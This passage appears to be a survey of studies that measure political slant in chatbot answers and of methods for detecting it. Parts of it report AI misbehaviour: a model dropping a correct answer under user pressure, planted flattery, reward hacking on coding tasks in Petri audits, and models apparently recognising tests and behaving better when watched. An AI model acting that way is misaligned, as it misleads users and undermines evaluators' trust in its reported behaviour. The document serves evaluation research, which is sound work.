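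This seems to conflict with Timoneda's experiment, in which five of six systems took the same position on climate change with every user. But his scripted users only revealed their politics and pressed for a direct answer, while the UNESCO team told the models that they were wrong. Contradiction may be a stronger pressure than a hint about the user's views. The UNESCO result also doesn't show that the models gave way because the subject was political. GPT-4 abandoned the correct chemical formula for sodium bicarbonate, a nonpolitical subject, after a hesitant suggestion from the user. A fair test would challenge the same models in the same words on facts from a nonpolitical subject.

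Accuracy can also fall for reasons unrelated to politics or pressure. In the UNESCO tests, it averaged 88.6% in English and 78.3% in Swahili, a larger difference than CrowdStrike found between its baseline prompts and those mentioning Tibet.

The models did much worse on climate policy. The researchers asked them 656 questions about whether two policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as the sum of their separate effects. They took the correct answers from En-ROADS, a program that simulates the effects of policy and technology on emissions and warming. The models averaged 33.8%, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. If the models are mostly guessing, a political lean could easily affect their answers, as in the economic study. Overall accuracy wouldn't show this, so a researcher would have to sort the errors by type of policy and check, for example, whether models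 overrate subsidies for renewable energy and underrate nuclear power.

*Climate in the Machine*, a doctoral thesis from City University of Hong Kong, finds that models' errors do have a consistent direction, as they tend to exaggerate the effects of climate change compared with the expert consensus. Grok drew the opposite complaint because its replies played down the danger. A political lean could cause the exaggeration, but so could pretraining on a lot of alarming news coverage.

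Other studies of models' attitudes to the environment have had mixed results. The 31 models in *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) leaned progressive and shifted towards the user's stated ideology, but in *AI and Climate Change Discourse*, Locatelli, Dutenhefner and colleagues found no significant bias towards particular demographic groups. Questions about attitudes have no correct answer, so neither result shows that a model gets facts wrong.

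Models' predictions of other people's attitudes can be checked against survey responses. In *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025), models predicted the views of 978 survey respondents. They overestimated concern about climate change in the less concerned groups and underestimated it in the more concerned groups. An evaluator who tested only the less concerned groups would have reported a green bias, when the models were underestimating how much Americans disagree.

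## Audits of political slant and ratings by users

Most published figures on chatbots' political slant come from audits that use questions about immigration, taxes, the death penalty and other political subjects, so they measure slant in political answers. The main exception is OpenAI's estimate for ordinary ChatGPT traffic, which also covers technical questions.

### OpenAI's evaluation

In October 2025 OpenAI published the results of a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics from US party platforms and cultural disputes. OpenAI wrote the five questions to range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative, with a neutral one in the middle. The neutral question on the border is about its role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded", followed by a question about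 why "we" don't use the military.

An LLM grader, GPT-5 thinking, scored each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looked for five faults, which OpenAI calls axes of bias:

- user invalidation, where the answer dismisses the user's view in political terms, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes
- user escalation, where the answer repeats and amplifies the user's political stance
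- personal political expression, where the model presents a political opinion as its own
- asymmetric coverage, where the answer favours one of several legitimate viewpoints although the user didn't ask for one side
- political refusals, where the model declines a political question without a valid reason

The older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Neutral and slightly slanted questions led to little or no bias. Charged questions, especially liberal ones, led to moderate bias.

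It is hard to tell how much avoidable bias these scores represent, because even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero. If the reference answers scored 0.05 (an invented figure), a fall from 0.107 to 0.075 would remove more than half of the avoidable bias, although the score fell by only 30%. An average also hides rare faults, since one answer with the maximum score among 499 perfect ones raises it by only 0.002.

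For technical answers, the biggest gap is that no axis covers political content unrelated to the question. The hedged paragraph on South Africa that Grok added to unrelated replies offered no opinion of its own, gave both sides and didn't dismiss or amplify anything the user had said. A grader following the five definitions could score it close to zero. A grader might count "energy justice" as personal political expression or as ordinary description.

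OpenAI also left out answers that use web search, because search relies on separate systems to find and select sources. A chatbot that looks up battery prices could repeat a campaign group's vocabulary from a source, and this evaluation wouldn't detect it.

### The estimate for real traffic

OpenAI then applied the same method to a representative sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses show signs of political bias. No other audit described here estimates how often political bias occurs in everyday use. But the estimate is the company's own, and OpenAI does not give the sample size or the score at which an answer counts as biased. Even if the grader found no biased answers, OpenAI would need a sample of about 30,000 answers to establish a rate below 0.01% with 95% confidence.

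OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions. Political questions of any kind also seem to be rare. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) classified 32,100 (1.8%) of 1.77 million prompts that people had sent to chatbots as related to political issues. The true share was probably higher, because the study searched only the English prompts. If 2% of ChatGPT's prompts are political and all the biased answers are replies to those prompts, OpenAI's estimate implies that fewer than 1 in 200 political answers show signs of bias.

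The estimate is less informative about technical answers, since the grader wasn't checking specifically for irrelevant politics. With faults this rare, the grader's own errors could also distort the result. Even at a rate just under 0.01%, a service that gives a billion answers a day could produce almost 100,000 biased ones.

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* criticises OpenAI for providing no way to reproduce its work and little detail on how it developed the questions.

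### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that anyone can rerun, because the company released the prompts and the grader's instructions. The test contains 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair make similar requests from opposing political perspectives, for example about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Tasks include persuasive essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence.

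Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. A pair of answers, one for each side, counted as even-handed if both were helpful and had similar depth and strength of evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other got a low score. The grader separately recorded whether answers acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused.

In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The Claude models ran with a system prompt that told them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Gemini got the highest score without one, but Anthropic found that system prompts can appreciably change the result, so ChatGPT, which has one, might do better than GPT-5 did in this test.

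Anthropic's later models have similar scores. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms* gives 96% for Sonnet 4.6 and 95% for Opus 4.7 in April 2026. In the system card for Opus 4.8, which describes its safety tests, Anthropic reports that the model is substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives. Models have more room to improve on that measure, since in the 2025 test Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing perspectives in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%.

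Because a model's grades of its own answers are open to doubt, Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a smaller sample. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar exercise. This shows that the two models apply the instructions consistently, but both could still miss the same kinds of slant.

Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes where the two graders, GPT-5 and Claude, disagreed. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer only acknowledged that the issue was complex and that people had different perspectives, or in which one side got a clearly more persuasive answer. Claude failed these pairs. The graders differed most on Llama 4, so its low score depends partly on which model did the grading.

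Paired prompts detect differences between two answers, so they can't detect a habit that affects both equally. If a chatbot wrote "energy justice" in its replies to both a Democrat and a Republican, the pair would still be even-handed. Paired prompts are better suited to detecting sycophancy and uneven quality. They could reveal, for example, that a chatbot sizes a battery more carefully for one party's office than for the other's.

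### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six chatbots political questions and limited each answer to 30 words. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports how often the answers contained only left-leaning arguments.

| Chatbot | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
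| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

The 30-word limit probably exaggerated a lean that already existed. With so little space, a chatbot that would normally explain both sides may give only the argument it rates as stronger. But the limit doesn't make one-sided answers inevitable, since Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers. It also doesn't explain the direction of the lean. If the chatbots had dropped arguments at random, they would have kept right-leaning ones about as often as left-leaning ones, yet GPT-5.5 gave an exclusively right-leaning answer only once.

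The choice of questions may also have contributed. One asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, and only Gemini offered an argument in favour. A conservative could easily oppose such a conquest, so opposing it isn't good evidence of a left-wing lean. The Decoder also objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights.

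A word limit would probably have the opposite effect on a technical question. Thirty words are just enough to give the battery's size, compare the cost of a generator and warn about carbon monoxide. That leaves little space for a slogan, so an auditor who set such a limit would probably underestimate how much unprompted political language chatbots use.

### Writing tasks from real users

*IssueBench* tests a more common use of chatbots, help with writing. Röttger and colleagues removed the subject from real requests to make 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about". They combined these with neutral, positive and negative versions of 212 political issues to make 2,490,576 prompts. A language model then labels each text the chatbot writes by how strongly it supports or opposes the issue.

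The researchers tested eight models from late 2024 and counted a model as having a clear tendency on an issue if at least half its texts had the same label. With neutral prompts, every model had a clear tendency on at least 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of the 212 issues, and 111 of those tendencies were positive or negative rather than neutral. On 20 issues that the researchers could compare with public opinion, all the models were much closer to Democratic voters than to Republican voters.

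The benchmark can't show whether political language appears in programming help, because early in the process the researchers discarded prompts that mentioned "python" or other coding keywords. That was a sensible way to find political writing tasks, but it removed the requests where political wording would be most out of place. Röttger and colleagues note that others could apply the same process to other uses of chatbots.

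In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), a team led by Chalmers University of Technology, adapted the method for the Swedish election of September 2026. They translated 77 of the templates, combined them with 107 policy proposals, most of them from Swedish voter guides, and sent six models 148,302 prompts in total. The table shows, for neutral prompts, the number of proposals on which at least half of a model's texts had the given label.

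| Model | Neutral or balanced | Only supportive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 77 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 |
| Mistral Large | 22 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 |

"Supportive" means in favour of the proposal as worded, whether it comes from the left or the right. No model mostly opposed any proposal, perhaps because the prompts weren't entirely neutral. The researchers' example of a neutral prompt is a request for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, so a model that writes in favour is doing what the user asked.

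Responses to two gender proposals also suggest that the models tended to agree with proposals as worded. On a scale from −2 (opposed) to +2 (supportive), the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, a conservative proposal. A model with a consistent left-wing position would have supported the first and opposed the second.

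Grok scored −0.46 on the first proposal and +1.92 on the second, and its answers to both were more conservative than the others'. A tendency to agree can't explain this difference, because the two proposals point in opposite political directions. Grok's answers were also more supportive than the others' of deporting people for minor offences and of requiring health and school staff to report undocumented migrants.

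Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) says the models often ended up towards the middle of Swedish politics. All six were closest to the Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The scoring could produce this closeness to moderate parties. Neutral texts count as 0, while every party's position counts as −2, −1, +1 or +2. A model that wrote only neutral texts would therefore be closest to the party with the fewest strong positions, even if it had no political lean. This is most likely to affect GPT, whose texts were usually neutral.

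The results are preliminary. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled all the texts, and the researchers haven't finished checking its labels against those of human coders. They also tested each prompt without the earlier conversation that a regular user would have.

### Why the audits disagree

The same companies' models look quite different from one audit to the next.

| Audit | What the model had to write | GPT | Claude |
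|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Similar requests from opposing sides | Even-handed in 89% of pairs | Even-handed in 94–95% of pairs |
| Washington Post (figures from The Decoder) | A political answer of at most 30 words | Only left-leaning arguments in 80% of answers | Only left-leaning arguments in 43% of answers |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | Essays, posts and memos in Swedish | Mostly neutral on 77 of 107 proposals | Mostly neutral on 31 of 107 proposals |

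GPT is more one-sided than Claude in the Washington Post's test but more often neutral in the Swedish one. Response length may explain much of the difference. The Swedish test allowed 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, which is enough for GPT to set out both sides. Bruinsma and colleagues haven't yet compared their short formats, such as tweets, with essays, which would test the effect of length on the same models and proposals. The audits also used different model versions, languages and questions, so length probably isn't the whole explanation.

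Anthropic's high even-handedness scores for Claude are compatible with the Washington Post's result, because a model can write equally good essays for either side on request and still choose a left-leaning argument when it has only 30 words and nobody has specified a side. Anthropic's scores measure the first ability, while the Post's test measures something closer to a default position.

OpenAI's results are harder to reconcile with the Post's. An answer that gives only left-leaning arguments on a disputed question should count as asymmetric coverage, but OpenAI's estimate implies that biased answers are rare. The results may differ because real users seldom impose a 30-word limit, because GPT-5.5 is a later model than those OpenAI evaluated, or because OpenAI used a higher threshold for bias. Grading the Post's answers with OpenAI's instructions would help explain the difference, but OpenAI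 has published only a simplified version of them.

Political quizzes can also give results that conflict with other tests or with each other. In Brookings' tests, the conservative chatbot Arya gave conservative answers to almost every question on two political quizzes, but in the Washington Post's test it gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Arya's makers may have trained it mainly to pick conservative options from a list, though its behaviour may also have changed between the tests. Grok moved to the right on one of the Brookings quizzes, yet the other classified it as an "establishment liberal".

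Some audits count political slant together with other faults. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI in which four chatbots answered more than 3,100 questions on politics, healthcare and other news topics. The study found that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36% contained a factual error. If those errors are the only failures on accuracy, at least 54% of the answers about elections failed only on bias or sources, but the combined figure doesn't show how many of these were politically slanted.

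An audit's results therefore apply mainly to the kind of request it used. None of these formats resembles the refrigerator question, which raises no political issue.

### Slant as users perceive it

Researchers can ask the public which answers seem slanted instead of defining bias in advance. According to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet*, OpenAI's researchers think the public probably perceives more bias than they measured.

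Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall ran the largest such survey described here. They collected answers from 24 models by eight companies to 30 political questions on subjects such as school vouchers, birthright citizenship and the death penalty. Participants compared pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). The survey gathered 180,126 assessments from 10,007 Americans, about 18 each.

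*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that participants perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats perceived a weaker one in the models of seven. The Democrats' ratings are more persuasive evidence of a slant because people tend to regard views close to their own as neutral.

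Participants perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times as strong as in Google's. On average, they saw the models of Musk's xAI as the second most left-leaning and those of Google and DeepSeek as close to neutral. In the Washington Post's test, by contrast, 70% of DeepSeek's answers contained only left-leaning arguments. But the survey dates from spring 2025, so it covered older models.

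The researchers also tested a simple remedy by telling the models to take a neutral stance. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), the models then expressed more ambivalence and users perceived their answers as more neutral. Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. On the death penalty, a Google model's neutral answer included strong arguments from both sides and a statement that there was no widespread consensus.

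The neutral answers also used words such as "balance", "complex" and "careful consideration" more often. Participants may have reacted to the added arguments, this vocabulary or both. Similarly, GPT-5, when used as a grader, passed answers that did little more than call an issue complex. A researcher could separate the two effects by adding the cautious words to an answer without changing its arguments.

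### When the facts are settled

Public perception is a reasonable standard for judging slant in answers about the death penalty, where people can agree on the facts and still disagree about values. It is a poor standard for an answer about battery size, because a correct figure of 2,500 watt-hours would still be correct if many people thought it sounded left-wing.

Hall accepts this limit. He told Harrison that users may consider a factually wrong answer neutral and a correct one slanted, so neutrality is "not a panacea". He and his coauthors plan to test questions on which the facts are clear. He suggests that people may perceive bias in an answer simply because it claims to give only the facts.

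Training a chatbot to avoid perceived slant could therefore make its technical answers worse. If some raters regard any mention of race as political, for example, the chatbot could learn to leave race out of its reply to the laboratory manager choosing a kidney equation. Similarly, a general instruction to be neutral could encourage replies about climate science like the one in which Grok set official findings against claims that play down the danger.

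Ordinary readers also often lack the knowledge to notice when a technical answer omits important facts. Survey participants judged an Alibaba model's answer on the death penalty, which mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence, to be left-leaning. Many Americans know those arguments, but far fewer would notice that an answer about generators omitted carbon monoxide. Readers might therefore rate a dangerously incomplete answer as neutral.

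Users' ratings of slant are more useful for judging loaded wording once a specialist has confirmed the facts. If Democrats and Republicans both think that "energy justice" makes a correct battery calculation sound political, that is a good reason to remove the phrase, and no information is lost. If only one side objects, the ratings don't show whether the wording is loaded or those readers are unusually sensitive.

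### The US neutrality rules

In July 2025 President Trump issued an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which restricts federal purchases of language models to those that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". The order also gives developers a commercial reason to publish favourable test results. Fortune (2025) notes that Anthropic publicised its even-handedness scores while the administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI".

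Critics objected that nobody knew how to comply, and Axios reported in October 2025 that the requirements were still unclear. Hall writes in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration had offered no guidance on how to define or measure ideological bias, or how to avoid censorship. The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance to agencies in December 2025. It relies largely on contract terms and suppliers' documentation of their models, and doesn't prescribe a single test of bias.

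Brookings objects on more basic grounds, arguing that true neutrality is unattainable and that the administration is pressing companies to adopt conservative views in the name of neutrality. It points out that the order's broad definition of ideological bias includes concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". A supplier that trained its model to avoid these terms could make some technical answers worse, such as an explanation of why the medical profession dropped race from the kidney equation.

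## How to detect political wording in technical answers

Nobody seems to have validated a method for finding political wording in technical answers, but researchers have tested the likely parts of such a method on scientific papers, political essays and coding tasks. Such wording is probably rare, so even a method with a small error rate can produce more false detections than real ones.

### Word counts

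Counting words is easy, but an evaluator also needs to know each word's expected frequency. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) estimated this by projecting each word's frequency in earlier abstracts forward to 2024. It compared the observed and expected frequencies by subtraction, which highlights common words, and by division, which highlights rare ones. If "energy justice" went from appearing in 1 in 10,000 answers to 10 in 10,000, its frequency would increase tenfold, but by only 0.09 percentage points.

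During the Covid pandemic, almost all the words that appeared unusually often were content words such as "respiratory". In 2024 almost all were style words, which suggested that the writing had changed rather than the subject. A change in subject could also explain why a chatbot mentions carbon more often, since more users may be asking about it. An evaluator can rule this out by comparing answers to the same questions.

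Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, turned such counts into an estimate of how many papers chatbots had helped to write. If that share is β, the share of papers containing a given word is

q = (1 − β) × h + β × m

where h is the word's frequency in papers written without a chatbot and m its frequency in the others. Nobody can observe m, but it can't exceed 1, so

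β ≥ (q − h)/(1 − h)

In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, while the trend before 2023 predicted 33%. The gap is 17 points, but some abstracts written with chatbots would have contained "these" anyway, so chatbots must have helped with at least 0.17/0.67, or 25%, of all abstracts. To get closer to the true share, the researchers counted papers that contained at least one word from a large set, drawn from 379 words that chatbots overuse. In simulations with 100,000 documents a year, the estimate was always within 2 points of the true share.

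The formula also works for a list of political words. Suppose specialists use at least one listed word in 30% of their answers and a chatbot does so in 40%. If the chatbot's normal answers contain listed words as often as the specialists' do, at least 14% (0.10/0.70) of its answers are abnormal. An error of 2 percentage points is far too large when measuring a phrase that appears in one answer in 10,000.

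Evaluators also need to choose the reference text carefully, because recent papers may already contain the vocabulary they are looking for. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 89% of the biomedical papers from December 2025 show signs of chatbot assistance. Text from before 2023 avoids the problem but lacks newer technical terms. Projections from old text also become less reliable each year, because people pick up words that chatbots use often or deliberately avoid them.

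Longer texts are also more likely to include a listed word, so an evaluator should compare answers of similar length. The estimate for whole Methods sections was 54%, but it fell to 32% for 255-word extracts. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) added control words, which chatbots are not expected to overuse, and found no real change in their frequency. For battery questions, "voltage" could be a control word. If its frequency also differed between two sets of answers, the sets would probably differ in more than their political wording.

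### Partisan vocabulary

An evaluator also has to decide which words are political. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) took them from speeches in the US Congress between 2010 and 2022. He selected 1,000 two-word terms that Democrats used far more than Republicans, such as "gun violence", and 1,000 that Republicans used far more than Democrats, such as "southern border". He dropped terms that were rare in the New York Times.

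He then asked 20 chatbots and six base models for policy recommendations and comments on public figures, and calculated

lean = distance from Democrats' usage − distance from Republicans' usage

The distance is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of word frequencies are identical. All 20 chatbots had a negative lean, meaning that their usage was closer to the Democrats'. The base models leaned the same way but much less, though Rozado cautions that their incoherent writing may hide part of the lean.

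He checked the measure on a million articles from 48 news outlets. Its results correlated at 0.80 with the outlets' political ratings from AllSides, a service that classifies news media. The measure therefore works well on large collections of political text.

Counting partisan terms would work less well on technical answers, because many of the terms are topics rather than slogans. "Health insurance" is listed as a Democratic term and "fiscal year" as a Republican one, but an answer about payroll software may need both. Rozado also suggests that the Democratic terms may be more common in everyday English. An evaluator could partly correct for both problems by subtracting the partisan lean of specialists' answers to the same questions. Even then, the count would miss slogans that aren't on the list and answers that leave out inconvenient facts.

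### Matched prompts

Counting words can reveal a political phrase but not what triggered it. Comparing answers to matched prompts can identify the trigger, but it misses a phrase that appears equally often in the answers to both versions. Anthropic's test of even-handedness has the same limitation.

An irrelevant edit can change a model's answer. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) put models through political role-plays and reworded the scenarios without changing their meaning. Late in the conversations, scores on a 20-point scale varied across the rewordings by about 1.1 points more than they did for direct questions. An evaluator who changes "Democratic" to "Republican" should therefore also test a change with no political meaning, such as "chess club" to "tennis club". The result is evidence of a political effect only if the political change alters the answer more than the neutral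 change does.

### LLM graders

An LLM grader can read far more answers than people can, and it can recognise a slogan that isn't on a list. For unprompted political language, the grader should answer three questions about each suspicious passage:

- Did the user ask for it?
- Would a specialist need it for a correct, complete and safe answer?
- Does its wording favour one political side?

The grader should quote the passage before judging it, so that people can check the judgment. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports that its grader invented fewer details when it had to extract quotations first.

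LLM graders agree only moderately with people about the political lean of answers. Fu and colleagues had three people rate the lean of 100 answers and compared their average rating with that of three LLM graders. The correlation was 0.63, so the LLM scores explained about 39% of the variation in the human ratings. The researchers deliberately chose the condition on which the graders agreed least.

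Some of that disagreement comes from inconsistency among the human raters. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), human raters also had trouble scoring the bias of single answers consistently, and the grader differed from them about as much as they differed from each other. Graders followed the overall trend better than they judged individual answers, so they are better suited to comparing two models' averages than to proving that a particular answer is slanted.

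### The grader's own slant

A grader may also have a political lean. Khetan and Khetan tested for this with three control answers, one left-leaning, one right-leaning and one balanced. Three graders scored them from −100 (right) to +100 (left). The averages were +50.1 for the left-leaning answer, −62.3 for the right-leaning one and +15.5 for the balanced one.

The researchers chose three graders whose own answers differed politically, including Grok 4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, but all three gave the balanced answer nearly the same score. Agreement between graders therefore doesn't show that they are neutral, and using graders with different leans may not cancel the error.

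A shift of this size can change a study's conclusions. In the main results, Grok averaged −7.8, which is close to the centre, and Llama averaged +38.6. If balance is really at +15.5, Grok is 23.3 points to the right of it and Llama is 23.1 points to the left, so they lean about equally far. This correction depends on a single control answer, which may itself have leaned left.

An evaluator can measure a grader's slant by swapping the political direction of a phrase in a technical answer and changing nothing else. One version of an answer about batteries would end with "a first step towards energy justice" and the other with "a first step towards energy freedom". Suppose the grader flags 140 of 200 answers with the left-wing phrase and 190 of the same 200 with the right-wing one. Its sensitivity, the share of real faults it catches, is then 70% for the left-wing phrase and 95% for the right-wing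 one. A chatbot that used both phrases equally often would seem to use the right-wing one 36% more often.

The two phrases need to be equally provocative. This is hard to arrange, as Fulay and colleagues' mismatched pairs of statements showed, but people with different political views could rate the phrases beforehand. The test should also include harmless answers that need a political term, such as a tax credit or the race term in the kidney equation, because a grader's false alarms can also be politically biased.

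Another check is to hide names from graders. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which compares models' answers about international conflicts, had graders rescore some answers with the countries' identities masked, and the scores changed only slightly. An evaluator of technical answers should likewise hide which chatbot wrote each answer and, unless the grader needs it, which party the user supports.

### Blind human raters

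People are still the best judges of whether wording sounds loaded, if they come from different political sides and don't know which chatbot they are rating. They should see the answer with and without the suspect phrase, in random order, so their opinion of the subject doesn't affect the comparison.

Using several raters per passage reduces the effect of individual inconsistency. If each rater objects to 70% of loaded passages and 20% of harmless ones, a majority of five will object to 84% of the loaded passages and 6% of the harmless ones. This calculation is valid only if the raters make independent mistakes, and five raters from one party might all miss the same familiar phrase.

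The raters should judge only the tone, after a specialist has checked that the answer is correct and complete.

### Petri and Bloom

Two free tools, Petri and Bloom, automate much of an evaluation. With Petri, a researcher describes a situation, and an auditor model talks to the model under test as the user, simulating any software that model needs. A judge model then scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri in its safety assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Petri is mainly for exploration, and Anthropic warns that its scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, though they are generally useful for comparing models.

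Bloom measures a behaviour that a researcher has already identified. It invents many situations in which the behaviour might occur, runs them and reports the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10 for it. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) tested Bloom on models with secret instructions to behave oddly, for example by flattering users. It distinguished these models from ordinary ones for nine of ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. On 40 transcripts, the best judge model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the researchers' own scores, and the next best model's had 0.75.

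Those behaviours were deliberate and often affected a whole conversation, so the results don't show that Bloom would detect one political adjective. Gupta's team also considers the tool less suitable for checking whether code or mathematics is correct, or for tests that change exactly one word. However, Bloom can send fixed prompts, which would help with matched comparisons.

A bigger problem for this subject is that an auditor can cause the behaviour it is looking for. Early versions of Petri's auditor often asked leading questions, and political language that follows a leading question is not unprompted. The model that writes the test questions can also affect their political slant. When Bloom's developers had several models write political questions, GPT-5 wrote almost only neutral ones, Grok 4 wrote the most questions charged in the Democrats' direction, and Kimi K2 wrote significantly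 more charged in the conservative direction.

Small changes to the set-up can alter the results. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026), one of the few validations on technical work, used Petri to test coding agents. It scored reward hacking, in this case cheating on an impossible coding task, from 1 to 10. Giving the auditor records of the tested model's earlier behaviour, with a summary of the benchmark they came from, raised the average score in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. The summary alone produced most of the increase. Giving the auditor an existing software project to imitate lowered another score from 4.8 to 1.3.

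Neither addition had a consistent effect on sycophancy, which here meant supporting a bad code change under pressure from the user. Agreement among the three judges ranged from 0.63 to 0.75 across the behaviours, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Evaluators who report a rate from such a tool should therefore also publish the exact instructions and models they used.

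Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that more realistic scenarios and a filter for implausible messages reduced signs of this recognition in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool descriptions and software projects. Their score for how well audits pass for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but most audits were still easy to recognise. A real user's short question about a battery is presumably harder to recognise as a test than a long simulation.

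The safest way to use these agents here is to have them search for subjects and product settings that produce political wording, and then to use fixed questions to measure how often it appears.

### Looking for habits nobody suspected

Model comparison, or "model diffing", looks for any consistent difference between two models, so unlike the methods described so far, it doesn't require someone to suspect political wording in advance. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models the same 1,000 questions from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and the researchers' program grouped similar differences and summarised each group as a hypothesis. A grader then tested the hypotheses on 500 new questions.

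For one model, which had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the method produced the hypothesis that it gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. The description applied to only 17 of the 500 new questions (3.4%), but it identified the right model every time. In a comparison of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the method found that the newer one used far more tables. A separate count confirmed that the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%.

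The method missed a model's trained assumption that the user was a woman. Few of the questions were ones where the assumption could show, and it rarely did. The method could miss a hidden assumption that the user is progressive for the same reason. It is also likely to miss rare phrases, since a phrase that appears in 1 answer in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1,000. Comparing two models can't reveal a habit they share, so an evaluator should also compare their answers with specialists' answers.

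Some researchers compare two models' answers using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They pass the answers through a third model and look for features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that this method found bigger differences at lower cost than two methods based on language models. Kempf and colleagues found that their improved language-model method did about as well and described differences in more general terms. For political wording, a description such as "adds social commentary" would be more useful than a list of tokens.

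Researchers who have a model's parameters can compare its internal activity with another model's. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) did this in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, without searching for political features. They found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, and one for the belief that America is exceptional in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Strengthening these features made the models' answers take the corresponding political position.

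This method could reveal a government's official line that no American word list covers. In a test with artificial data, it found more of the real differences than a standard version of the technique, but it also produced more false alarms. Finding a political feature also doesn't show that the feature affects technical answers. To test that, researchers would have to check whether the feature is active while the model sizes a battery, then suppress it and see whether the wording changes.

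### Why rare faults defeat a good grader

Suppose 1 technical answer in 10,000 contains unprompted political language, which is roughly the upper limit of OpenAI's estimate for political bias in ChatGPT. Suppose also that a grader catches 90% of these answers and correctly passes 99% of the others. The table shows the grader's results on a million answers.

| | Political wording | No political wording |
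|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 |
| Passed | 10 | 989,901 |

The grader flags 10,089 answers, but only 90 of them (0.9%) are real cases. Reporting the flagged share as the rate of political wording would overstate that rate about a hundredfold.

Subtracting the expected false alarms doesn't solve the problem. Without any political wording, the grader would flag about 10,000 answers, give or take 100 by chance. The real cases add only 89 to that total, too few to distinguish from chance variation. If the false-alarm rate were 1.01% instead of the assumed 1%, that error alone would add 100 flags, more than the real cases do.

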